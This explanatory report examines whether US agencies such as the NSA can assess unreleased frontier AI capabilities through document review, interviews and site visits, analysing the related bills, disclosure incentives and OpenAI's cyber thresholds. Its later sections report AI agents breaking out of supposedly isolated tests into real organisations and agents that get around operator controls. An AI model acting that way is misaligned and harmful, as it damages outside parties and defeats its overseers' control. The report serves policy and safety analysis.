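# Can National Security Agencies Assess Frontier AI by Reviewing Documents, Interviewing Experts and Visiting Facilities?

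## The question and the American bill that raised it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including models that only their makers have used so far. In the United States, OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok) train most of them. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The US government built none of these models, so what it knows about a new one depends largely on what the developer (the company that trained it) chooses to disclose.

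Developers disclose some of this through safety frameworks, which are company policies that tie levels of capability to required safeguards. "Capability" here means what a system can do when someone competently tries to make it do it, which may differ from what it usually does. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy. In both, the company picks out a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for each, the level at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough. It promises to check its models against those thresholds and to add safeguards if a model crosses one, such as tighter protection of the weights or limits on who may use the model. A reader can learn from a framework what the company intends to do if a model turns out to have some ability, but not whether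 the newest model has it.

A security agency would like to know whether the newest model has dangerous capabilities, preferably before its release. A finished model can sit on the company's servers for weeks or months before release, and a spy could steal it during that time. If the model is very good at breaking into computer networks, the thief could use it as a weapon, and the people who defend networks may not know it exists.

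US agencies already accuse foreign companies of copying released models. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* describes a September 2026 advisory in which three agencies named six Chinese companies and said they had been extracting abilities from American models since at least late 2024. The technique, called distillation, trains one model on another model's outputs. It requires only access to a running model, so it is mostly a danger after release, whereas theft of the weights can happen earlier.

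Suppose an intelligence agency wants to know what an unreleased AI system can do, but does not run the system itself. Instead, it reads the company's documents, interviews experts and visits the company's facilities. What could the agency justifiably conclude from that evidence?

### The House bill of June 2025

On 11 June 2025, Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues from both parties proposed almost exactly this procedure when they introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), in the U.S. Congress. The bill would have given the work to the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which advises on protecting AI systems. The center is part of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Congress had given the center a basis in law in the previous year's defense act,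 as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

The center's task was to write an "AI Security Playbook" against the theft of advanced AI by foreign states and other well-resourced thieves. Much of the playbook would have been fairly ordinary security work. The NSA was to find the weak points in data centers and among developers, work out which components or "core insights" would help a thief most, and devise ways to detect and answer attacks. But the sponsors also wanted the director to identify any level of security so high that the government would have to be substantially involved in developing or overseeing the most advanced systems. They wanted a description of a hypothetical project to build such systems inside a highly secure government environment, down to personnel vetting and emergency plans. (A separate clause kept the search for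 such security levels from authorizing any regulation.)

While writing the playbook, the director was to engage with prominent developers and researchers in order to "assess and anticipate the capabilities of highly advanced AI systems". The House bill listed four ways of doing so:

- a "comprehensive review" of what companies have written about AI security, including their preparedness frameworks, their scaling policies and their rules for managing risk, along with "other matters";
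- interviews with subject matter experts;
- roundtable discussions and expert panels, which the bill exempted from the federal law on advisory committees;
- visits to facilities where companies develop AI.

The list does not include running the models. It is introduced by the words "including by", so the director could have added tests, and nothing in the bill forbade them. But the bill would have required the four listed methods and left testing optional. It also gave the NSA no power to compel developers to hand over documents or allow access to their facilities.

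The word "anticipate" makes the omission less odd than it looks, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. To predict what next year's systems will be able to do, an agency has to rely to some extent on plans, people and construction sites, however good its tests of current systems are.

### What the assessment was for

The capabilities that worried the sponsors appear in the bill's definition of "covered AI technologies", which are advanced AI systems whose critical capabilities, in the director's judgment, "would pose a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen". The sponsors' examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in any of these fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters; cyber offense (attacks on computer systems); model autonomy (acting for long stretches without a person in charge); persuasion; research and development;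 and self-improvement (helping to build better AI systems).

The director was to defend covered technologies, and a technology was covered only if the director judged it capable enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands. The NSA therefore had to assess capabilities before it could know what to guard. But the bill contained no test for making that judgment. "Human expert performance" could mean a better score than a graduate student's on a written exam or a successful piece of laboratory work, which are very different findings.

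The sponsors of the later Senate version also described its aim as defensive. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* quotes Senator Todd Young on adversaries racing to steal American systems and Senator Mark Kelly on spotting attacks early, but neither mentioned deciding whether a model was safe to release.

This affects how good the evidence has to be. An agency needs only a reasonable suspicion that a model is dangerous to decide that its weights deserve heavy protection, because a mistake would just mean some unnecessary security. It needs much stronger evidence to declare that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since a mistake would leave a dangerous model unguarded. Documents and interviews might well be enough to support a suspicion, but it is much less clear that they could ever show that a dangerous ability is absent.

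The document review also leaned towards security. It covered documents "pertaining to the security of AI systems", and the bill gave frameworks and policies as examples. It did not list system cards, in which developers report a model's test results, though "other matters" is broad enough to include them. Read literally, the bill would have had the NSA assess how dangerous a company's models were by reading its rules for handling dangerous models. Those rules are useful because they show which abilities the company thinks worth watching, but they don't measure how dangerous its models are.

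### The Senate's narrower wording

Young and Kelly introduced their version on 19 November 2025 as S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*. It kept the four methods and the examples of dangerous capabilities. It changed the playbook to "security guidance", added sabotage to theft as a threat, and dropped both the hypothetical government project to build advanced AI and the exemption from advisory-committee law.

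The most important change for this question is that the senators wrote "publicly available industry documents" where the House sponsors had written "industry documents". The House wording could cover anything a developer was willing to share, such as an internal test report, an unpublished risk assessment or the minutes of a meeting about whether a threshold had been crossed. The Senate wording limits the required review to documents a journalist could download. The NSA might understand those documents better than a journalist would, and could compare them with secret intelligence, but it would have to rely on the interviews and visits to learn anything from inside a company.

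The Senate bill did open another route. The director was to consult other parts of the government as appropriate, and the list shows how widely Washington has spread this work:

- the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office;
- the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also within Commerce;
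- the Department of Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises companies on defending their networks;
- the Department of Defense, of which the NSA is a part.

CAISI is the important name, because it tests frontier models. An NSA official who consulted it might get test results without running a test.

Both bills also pointed the NSA toward outside research centers that had studied how to protect models from well-resourced attackers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), a recent example of such research, lists 262 security controls against 31 ways of getting at model weights. The controls are meant to stop organized cybercrime and insiders, a less demanding goal than stopping the foreign intelligence services that the bills' sponsors had in mind.

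### What Congress enacted

Neither bill has become law on its own, but the idea went into the annual bills that fund and direct the intelligence agencies and the military. The House version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), introduced in September 2025, had a section headed "AI security playbook". The resulting provision, "Artificial Intelligence security guidance" (2025), became law on 18 December 2025 as Section 6601 of the yearly defense law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for FY2026.

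| | House bill | Senate bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Playbook | Security guidance | Security guidance |
| Duty to assess capabilities | Yes, by four methods | Yes, by the same four | None |
| Documents for review | "industry documents" | "publicly available industry documents" | No review required |
| List of dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | None |
| Outside collaboration | Required | Required | Optional, "on a voluntary basis" |
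| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None required |

Section 6601 still requires the NSA to identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, work out which parts of the supply chain or development process would help a hostile state, and set out strategies against theft and sabotage. It drops the four methods and the instruction to assess what the systems can do. Instead, the director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis," with other agencies, researchers and companies on the safety and security of AI models, and may supply computing resources for that work.

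Congress removed the NSA's obligation to examine capabilities but did not ban it from doing so. If a developer agrees, the NSA can still read its files, question its engineers and visit its data center, and Section 6601 gives the director a fairly solid legal basis for asking. An NSA director who never examines capabilities now complies with the law, as long as the security guidance is issued.

### Has the guidance appeared?

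As of mid-October 2026, the NSA seems not to have publicly released any document that it presents as the Section 6601 guidance. This is weaker evidence of inaction than it sounds, because the section sets no deadline and lets the director publish "at unclassified or classified levels" to whichever recipients seem appropriate. Developers could already have a classified version.

The distillation advisory is the closest public document to a general guide to protecting frontier AI. Its advice is useful but covers only one threat, copying a model through the interfaces that customers use. The House sponsors had included "exploitation of public interfaces" in their definition of theft. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies advised American developers to watch for anomalous accounts, subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, and share intelligence with one another.

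The center's other publications in 2026 have mostly been about using AI safely. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) reports on a May information sheet about a protocol that connects AI systems to outside tools. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent, during training or evaluation, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets around its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies distinguish these incidents from ordinary cyberattacks because the AI system itself causes them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the recommended steps include notifying the government. The government could learn a lot about what a model can do from an honest incident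 report, but would receive one only if the developer decided to send it.

The October document uses unfamiliar names because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The NSA's unit now appears as the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order applies the new term to whatever federal statutes already call AI, so only the vocabulary has changed.

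### The bills of 2026

Congress has returned to the NSA's center in its bills for fiscal 2027, but the four methods do not clearly appear in them. The fullest text is the Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, which the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May. Its section 704 would have the center offer outside researchers a secure test-bed, including access to companies' own models for testing before deployment, "with the consent of the vendors". Researchers could therefore run the models, the method missing from the 2025 list, but developers could still refuse. The director would share the findings with developers, who could choose whether to act on them. Section 701 would set up a three-year pilot program for passing intelligence about foreign threats to AI companies that serve the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department.

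The House has its own *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), H.R. 9624, introduced on 9 July. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved the bill later that month and announced that it would "codify and expand" the center's role. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* mentions more money for access to frontier models, a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and better sharing of information about AI threats, but no duty to review documents, interview experts or visit facilities. A news summary can easily leave out a subsection, so this is only modest evidence about the House text. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes provisions on autonomous weapons, procurement and incident reporting in the fiscal 2027 defense bills and mentions nothing resembling the 2025 list, but the same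 caution applies.

Meanwhile, Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense act gives the Pentagon part of the job of anticipating advanced AI. It requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defense officials, who must forecast the path of the technology and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues are lukewarm about the committee's prospects. It has no dedicated staff or budget and has to meet only once every three months. As of 30 June 2026, they could find no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, although the deadline was 1 April.

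## What counts as evidence of a capability

The House bill told the NSA to "assess and anticipate the capabilities" of advanced AI. That phrase runs together four questions, and an agency could have a good answer to one of them and almost no idea about the rest:

1. What can a released model do?
2. What can an unreleased model do?
3. What will models be able to do in a year?
4. Would a model's safeguards stop someone from misusing it?

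An agency can start testing released models without permission by opening an account, although customers usually get a version with the safeguards switched on. Only the developer can give it access to unreleased models, which may be well ahead of the released ones. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks of 2026 studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported a speedup of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR arrived at 1.9 times because it also counted unreleased models.

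Any answer about next year's models is a forecast. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously obstruct another twelve months of progress. But Infobae reports that METR changed its view of those obstacles several times during the study and was not confident in its conclusion. METR had seen the company's internal data, which an agency might not get to see.

A company can know that its model is dangerous without knowing whether its safeguards will hold. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a developer plans to publish a model's weights, tests reveal dangerous abilities, and engineers add safeguards to stop the model from answering prompts about biological weapons. Users may still find a way around those safeguards.

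Safeguards matter much less for the thefts that worried the bill's sponsors, because a thief with the weights can run the model without the company's filters and may be able to retrain it to stop refusing. So the NSA mostly needed to know what unreleased and future models could do without safeguards, which is what outsiders have the most trouble finding out.

### Capability, behavior and security

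When a model refuses a customer's request to write software for breaking into a bank, the customer learns how the model ordinarily behaves, but very little about whether it could write the software. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls a model's tendency to act in some way its "propensity" and criticizes existing tests for confusing propensity with capability or with the model's rules for refusing. A low score could mean that the model can't do the task, tends not to do it, or has learned to decline.

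Linguists and psychologists similarly distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and concludes that one success does not establish an ability and one failure does not rule it out. Its example is the false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A model that has not been trained to answer questions may fail because it cannot reply in the required format. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still reveal the ability, but a tester who looked only at its replies would miss it.

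This gap is the reason to define capability as what a competent attempt can get out of a model. Making that attempt, called elicitation, is a large part of direct testing. But even a carefully obtained score needs interpretation. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI tests, argues that testers treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means for that test. If a company reports that its model scored 80% on a biology exam, an agency still has to ask how the exam relates to making a weapon.

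A developer's security is different from its model's capability and behavior. If two companies hold identical copies of a model, one on an isolated, guarded network and the other on an employee's laptop, the laptop copy is much easier to steal but equally capable.

### Observation, testimony and inference

An agency can assess a model's capabilities by observing the model as it runs, relying on testimony (what people say or write about the model), or drawing inferences from inputs such as computing power. Document reviews, interviews and expert panels all produce testimony. A visit to a data center mostly supports inferences from inputs, though what the hosts say is also testimony. None of these methods lets the agency observe the model unless somebody runs it.

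These categories overlap somewhat. A system card is testimony about observations, because the company observed the model and the agency reads the company's account. If the company also hands over the complete records of its tests, the agency gets much closer to observing the model, although it still has to trust the company to provide the right records.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades outside audits on a four-level scale, partly by how much of this trust the assessor needs. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and the paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper considers neither of the top two levels feasible yet. If this is right, an agency that depends on voluntary documents and interviews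 cannot rule out such deception either.

Inputs can mislead in other ways. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speedup at Anthropic, so an agency that counted only chips would probably have missed the speedup.

### The argument for the four methods

The case for learning about capabilities through documents, interviews, panels and visits depends on four premises:

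1. Developers know what their systems can do.
2. Developers will disclose what they know.
3. The agency can interpret what they disclose.
4. The information stays true long enough to use.

If all four are true, the agency can learn what a system can do without running it. But the argument fails if any of them is false. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%.

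There is a decent case that developers know their systems. Wasil and colleagues observe that researchers at these companies are often among the first to notice certain capabilities and unexpected trends. But a company does not know whether its system has an ability if it has not looked for it, has looked badly, or has experts who cannot agree on what the results mean. Something like the last of these happened at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both Anthropic and METR were very unsure how to combine it.

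Disclosure fails when a developer has a reason to withhold information and nobody can compel it to share. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues pointed out that companies gave government testers access to their most advanced internal models only voluntarily, and the law that Congress passed in 2025 gave the NSA no power to require it. Employees may not be free to provide the missing information. The same paper quotes Right to Warn, an initiative by former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except their own companies. According to Brundage and colleagues, published information rarely contains enough detail for outsiders to know whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

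An agency can also misread the right documents. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. In its original review, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion could still have been true. METR had specialists and extra non-public material, and an official with neither might have copied Anthropic's conclusion into a briefing.

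Finally, information goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks" because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw it when those assumptions no longer hold. The House bill before the U.S. Congress allowed 270 days for the final report on the playbook. By comparison, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026, so a finding about the company's best model in July could have been two models behind by the end of October.

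Some findings last longer than others. Once an agency establishes that a model can do something dangerous, that remains true of that set of weights. A finding that the model can't do it may later prove wrong if someone builds a better tool for the model or finds a better way to prompt it. Facts about a company's management and safety culture also tend to change more slowly than facts about its models.

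### How much a denial is worth

A developer's statement can be useful evidence even if none of the four premises is certain. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, an agency believes there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed a capability threshold. The developer then provides a document stating that it has not. The agency thinks the developer was 95% likely to write this if it is true, and still 40% likely if it is false, because the developer's tests could have missed the capability or the developer might prefer not to admit it.

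On the agency's assumptions, of 1,000 models like this one, 300 have crossed the threshold and 700 have not. Developers write reassuring documents about 665 of the 700 (95%) and 120 of the 300 (40%). Of those 785 documents, 120 are wrong, or about 15%. The reassuring document therefore lowers the probability that this model has crossed the threshold from 30% to about 15%.

The same calculation can be done with odds. The odds that the model has not crossed start at 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 40, or about 2.4. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 5.5 to 1, which again means a 15% chance that the model has crossed.

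The result depends almost entirely on the 40% chance that the developer would deny a real crossing. The table varies that chance and keeps the other numbers fixed. Its last column adds a second, independent denial of equal strength.

| Chance of a denial if the model has crossed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a crossing after one denial | After a second, independent denial |
|---|---|---|---|
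| 5% | 19 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 8% | 2% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 15% | 7% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 21% | 15% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 27% | 23% |
| 95% | 1 | 30% | 30% |

The document doesn't contain this figure, so the agency has to estimate it from evidence such as how good the developer's tests are, how much an admission would harm the company, and whether its earlier statements turned out to be true. The company's honesty isn't enough, because a sincere company with poor tests can issue the same false denial as a dishonest company that has found the capability.

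Outside reviewers sometimes doubt a developer's judgment about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from these models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review is far from proof that Anthropic was wrong, but it suggests that an agency should not put the chance of a developer wrongly denying that it has crossed a threshold near zero, even if the developer invites outside review.

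An admission would be much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose that every document in the example either affirms or denies a crossing. Developers would then admit 60% of real crossings and wrongly announce a crossing for 5% of the other models, so an admission would raise the probability from 30% to about 84%. (This assumes that developers rarely exaggerate. A company trying to impress investors might.)

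The starting estimate matters too. An official who began at 60% instead of 30% would still estimate about 39% after reading the denial. Two officials could therefore agree on how reliable the developer is, read the same document, and disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

### When a second source adds nothing

Suppose the agency in the invented example now interviews an engineer, who also says that the model has not crossed the threshold. If she ran her own tests and is as reliable as the document, the probability that the model has crossed it falls from about 15% to about 7%. If she is only repeating the document, the probability stays at about 15%, because she would have said the same thing whether the document was right or wrong. Interviewing ten more colleagues who had only read the document would not lower the probability either.

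Real cases will often fall in between. If there is an even chance that the engineer is only repeating the document, her answer lowers the probability to about 11%. Two engineers who have never met could also make the same mistake by relying on one flawed test, and the agency would be counting that test twice. The agency needs sources that, if wrong, would be wrong for different reasons.

Adding a source can leave an agency worse off by changing what the first source chooses to reveal. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies people who begin with different beliefs. Roughly, each expects better information to move the other's opinion toward their own, on average. A developer that believes its model is safe may therefore expect an outside expert to persuade the agency, and decide against a costly disclosure of its own. In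 the paper's mathematical model, a receiver of information can lose from having more senders when disclosing verifiable information is costly, but not when the cost lies in concealing or falsifying it. The model shouldn't be assumed to describe the NSA's dealings with AI companies, but it counts against the idea that adding interviews and panels can do no harm.

### When silence is informative

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman picked it, and a sensible customer wonders about the charts he didn't show. An agency is in much the same position when a developer shows it only some test results.

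According to a well-known argument in economics, buyers should infer bad news from a seller's silence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains that the firm with the best news will disclose it, so the audience infers that every silent firm has something worse. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose too, and so on until every firm has disclosed. Economists call this "unraveling". If it worked perfectly, an agency could treat a missing test result as the worst possible result.

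*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the argument on 324 people in a laboratory. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to disclose it, with no option to lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should disclose it, and receivers should take silence to mean a 1.

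About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 disclosed their number, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet, which was profitable because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Receivers did not correct this mistake over 45 rounds unless they learned the true number after every round and also took turns as the sender. Security officials may well be warier than laboratory volunteers, and the authors warn that the size of the effect is hard to carry over to other settings. But an agency rarely gets the feedback that taught the volunteers to be suspicious. It might not find out for years, if ever, what a silent company had known.

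Unraveling also fails if the sender might have nothing to disclose, because a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none, and a sender with none can't prove it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces this point to work by Dye in 1985. The invented model discussed earlier has a 30% chance of having crossed a threshold. If its developer always shares good test results and always hides bad ones, silence raises that probability to about 81% when there is a 90% chance that the developer ran the test, but only to about 32% when there is a 10% chance.

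An agency that hears nothing about a test should find out whether the company ran it. This could be easier to learn than the result, since colleagues may remember the work and computers keep records of it. A careful company could still avoid having a result to disclose by never running the test. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research on sellers who choose not to collect data about their products so that nobody can later demand it.

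Companies also withhold reassuring evidence for reasons unrelated to danger. In November, METR published a report from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the material was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons would apply to reassuring and alarming evidence alike, which makes the gaps harder to interpret. In the invented example, suppose the developer very probably (90%) ran the test but would hide half of its good results to protect trade secrets. Silence then raises the probability of a crossing to about 44%, compared with 81% for a developer that hides only bad results.

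A result showing that a model is extraordinarily capable may please investors but alarm a security agency, so it isn't obvious which results an AI company would count as good news. In the unraveling argument, sellers know what their audience wants, but a developer that has to please both audiences may find it safest to disclose little to either.

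## Reviewing developers' documents

Developers publish a great deal, despite having reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is 186 pages long. Most of the documents an analyst could download are safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports or incident reports. System cards give test results and judgments for one model, usually when the company releases it. Risk reports, published every few months, describe the dangers from a company's models as a whole. Incident reports describe something that went wrong.

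### Inside a safety framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) commits the company to tracking an ability only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path from the ability to harm, and testers must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be impossible to cause in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy.

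OpenAI set two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three abilities that qualified. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards. A model at Critical could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

The condition about measurement has an awkward effect. An ability can be dangerous and still get no threshold because nobody knows how to test for it yet. OpenAI puts some of these in "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. The House bill's list of dangerous fields therefore matches OpenAI's only in part:

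| Field in the House bill | Treatment in OpenAI's framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High and Critical thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research category |
| Cyber offense | High and Critical thresholds |
| Model autonomy | Research categories (long-range autonomy, self-replication) |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework; OpenAI relies on its usage rules |
| Research and development | AI research only, under self-improvement |
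| Self-improvement | High and Critical thresholds |

An NSA analyst who relied on this document would have found no threshold for persuasion or nuclear weapons. OpenAI says it set no nuclear threshold because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The government probably knows more about this field than OpenAI does. Unlike most of OpenAI's staff, officials with clearances could judge a model's answers about warhead design, so they would learn very little from reading OpenAI's documents.

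The framework is more useful for deciding what to ask. OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best available tools. It starts with automated tests. Each has a warning score, chosen in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which can order "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts. An analyst could therefore ask OpenAI which version it tested, whether the group ordered a deep dive, and what the warning scores were, since the framework does not give them.

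It also allows the group to conclude on fairly weak evidence that a model is below High. The group can do so without further study if the automated test results stay under their warning scores, even though OpenAI writes that it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI calls the decision a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so the group may do much more than the minimum, but a reader who sees only the verdict can't tell whether it did.

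The thresholds are loosely worded. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, calls the High threshold for cyber offense vague and objects that it requires "automating" attacks, when AI might massively strengthen human hackers first. The second objection is debatable, because OpenAI says a High model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by" automating them, which leaves some room for other ways. But two careful readers could still disagree about whether the same model had reached High, which the framework is meant to settle.

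OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the danger differently, and its definition of cyber offense includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A model that turned mediocre hackers into good ones, but still needed them to carry out attacks, would easily fit this description but might not count as High. So an analyst has to check which of a company's documents a claim refers to.

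### What the other documents add

A system card describes a particular model, so it can support conclusions that a framework cannot. OpenAI promises that for major releases it will publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked ability and its reasons for going ahead with the release. An analyst should read the results and the verdicts separately. Suppose OpenAI reports in a card that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking exercises and is below the High threshold. Another tester could repeat the exercises and check the 60%. The verdict depends on how OpenAI interprets its own threshold, so someone could accept every number in the card and still reject the verdict.

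The main weakness of system cards for a security agency is that developers publish them when they release a model. An unreleased model may therefore have no card, even though thieves could already steal it.

Developers' risk reports can alert agencies to unreleased models. Anthropic's August report disclosed one more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). An analyst who followed only Anthropic's releases would have missed it. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) had been skeptical of these reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits the company with revealing alarming things it could have withheld, provided it is not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the report cannot check whether that condition holds.

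Incident reports are the quickest way to reach a firm conclusion about capability, because they describe what a model did outside the conditions its developers had planned. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. A reviewer can conclude from this, without a threshold definition, that the agents could break into a real company.

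A developer's explanation of an incident deserves more suspicion than the bare facts. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported that month in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later walked this back. The dispute hardly matters for assessing capability, since the models got in either way, but it matters a lot for assessing what the models tend to do when nobody has told them to attack anything.

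### Cyber offense at OpenAI, from High to Critical

OpenAI's published statements about its models' hacking ability cover every stage from a general warning to an announcement that a threshold had been crossed, so they are a fair test of what a careful reader could have known and when.

Under the definitions, which date from April 2025, a High model removes obstacles to hacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. To count as Critical, a model must be able either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no Critical model.

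In December 2025, OpenAI warned that it was planning as if each new model might reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives the scores behind the warning. GPT-5 scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

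A reader could infer that OpenAI's models were improving quickly at this kind of puzzle and that the company expected a High model before long. The 76% alone did not show that a model had reached High, because such exercises are built to be solvable and usually have nobody defending them. Axios notes that OpenAI gave a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025 and released a model rated High, ChatGPT Agent, in July. Given that precedent, a reader in December could reasonably have expected a High cyber model within a few months.

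OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber offense, and OpenAI did so as a precaution.

A company can sensibly decide to apply safeguards as a precaution even when it thinks the model is probably not High. Suppose that leaving a High model unprotected would cause nine times the loss of protecting a weaker model unnecessarily. To minimize its expected loss, the company should apply the safeguards whenever it thinks the chance that the model is High is more than 10%. At exactly 10%, the expected losses are equal, because a 10% chance of losing nine units matches a 90% chance of losing one.

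With these invented numbers, a reader who knows that a company took the precaution can infer only that its estimate was above 10%. Concluding that the model had reached High would require a much higher probability, perhaps 90%. Reporting "treated as High" as "reached High" in a briefing would have overstated the evidence, although an agency deciding how heavily to guard the model's weights could have acted on either statement.

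The High rating also covered a wide range of hacking ability. OpenAI still gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reader in the summer of 2026 could not tell from the rating alone how much better at hacking the newer models were.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the test results had come in over the previous few days and that the company had reached its conclusion the night before. The announcement was prompt, but it contains no scores and attributes the conclusion only to preliminary tests and "expert assessments".

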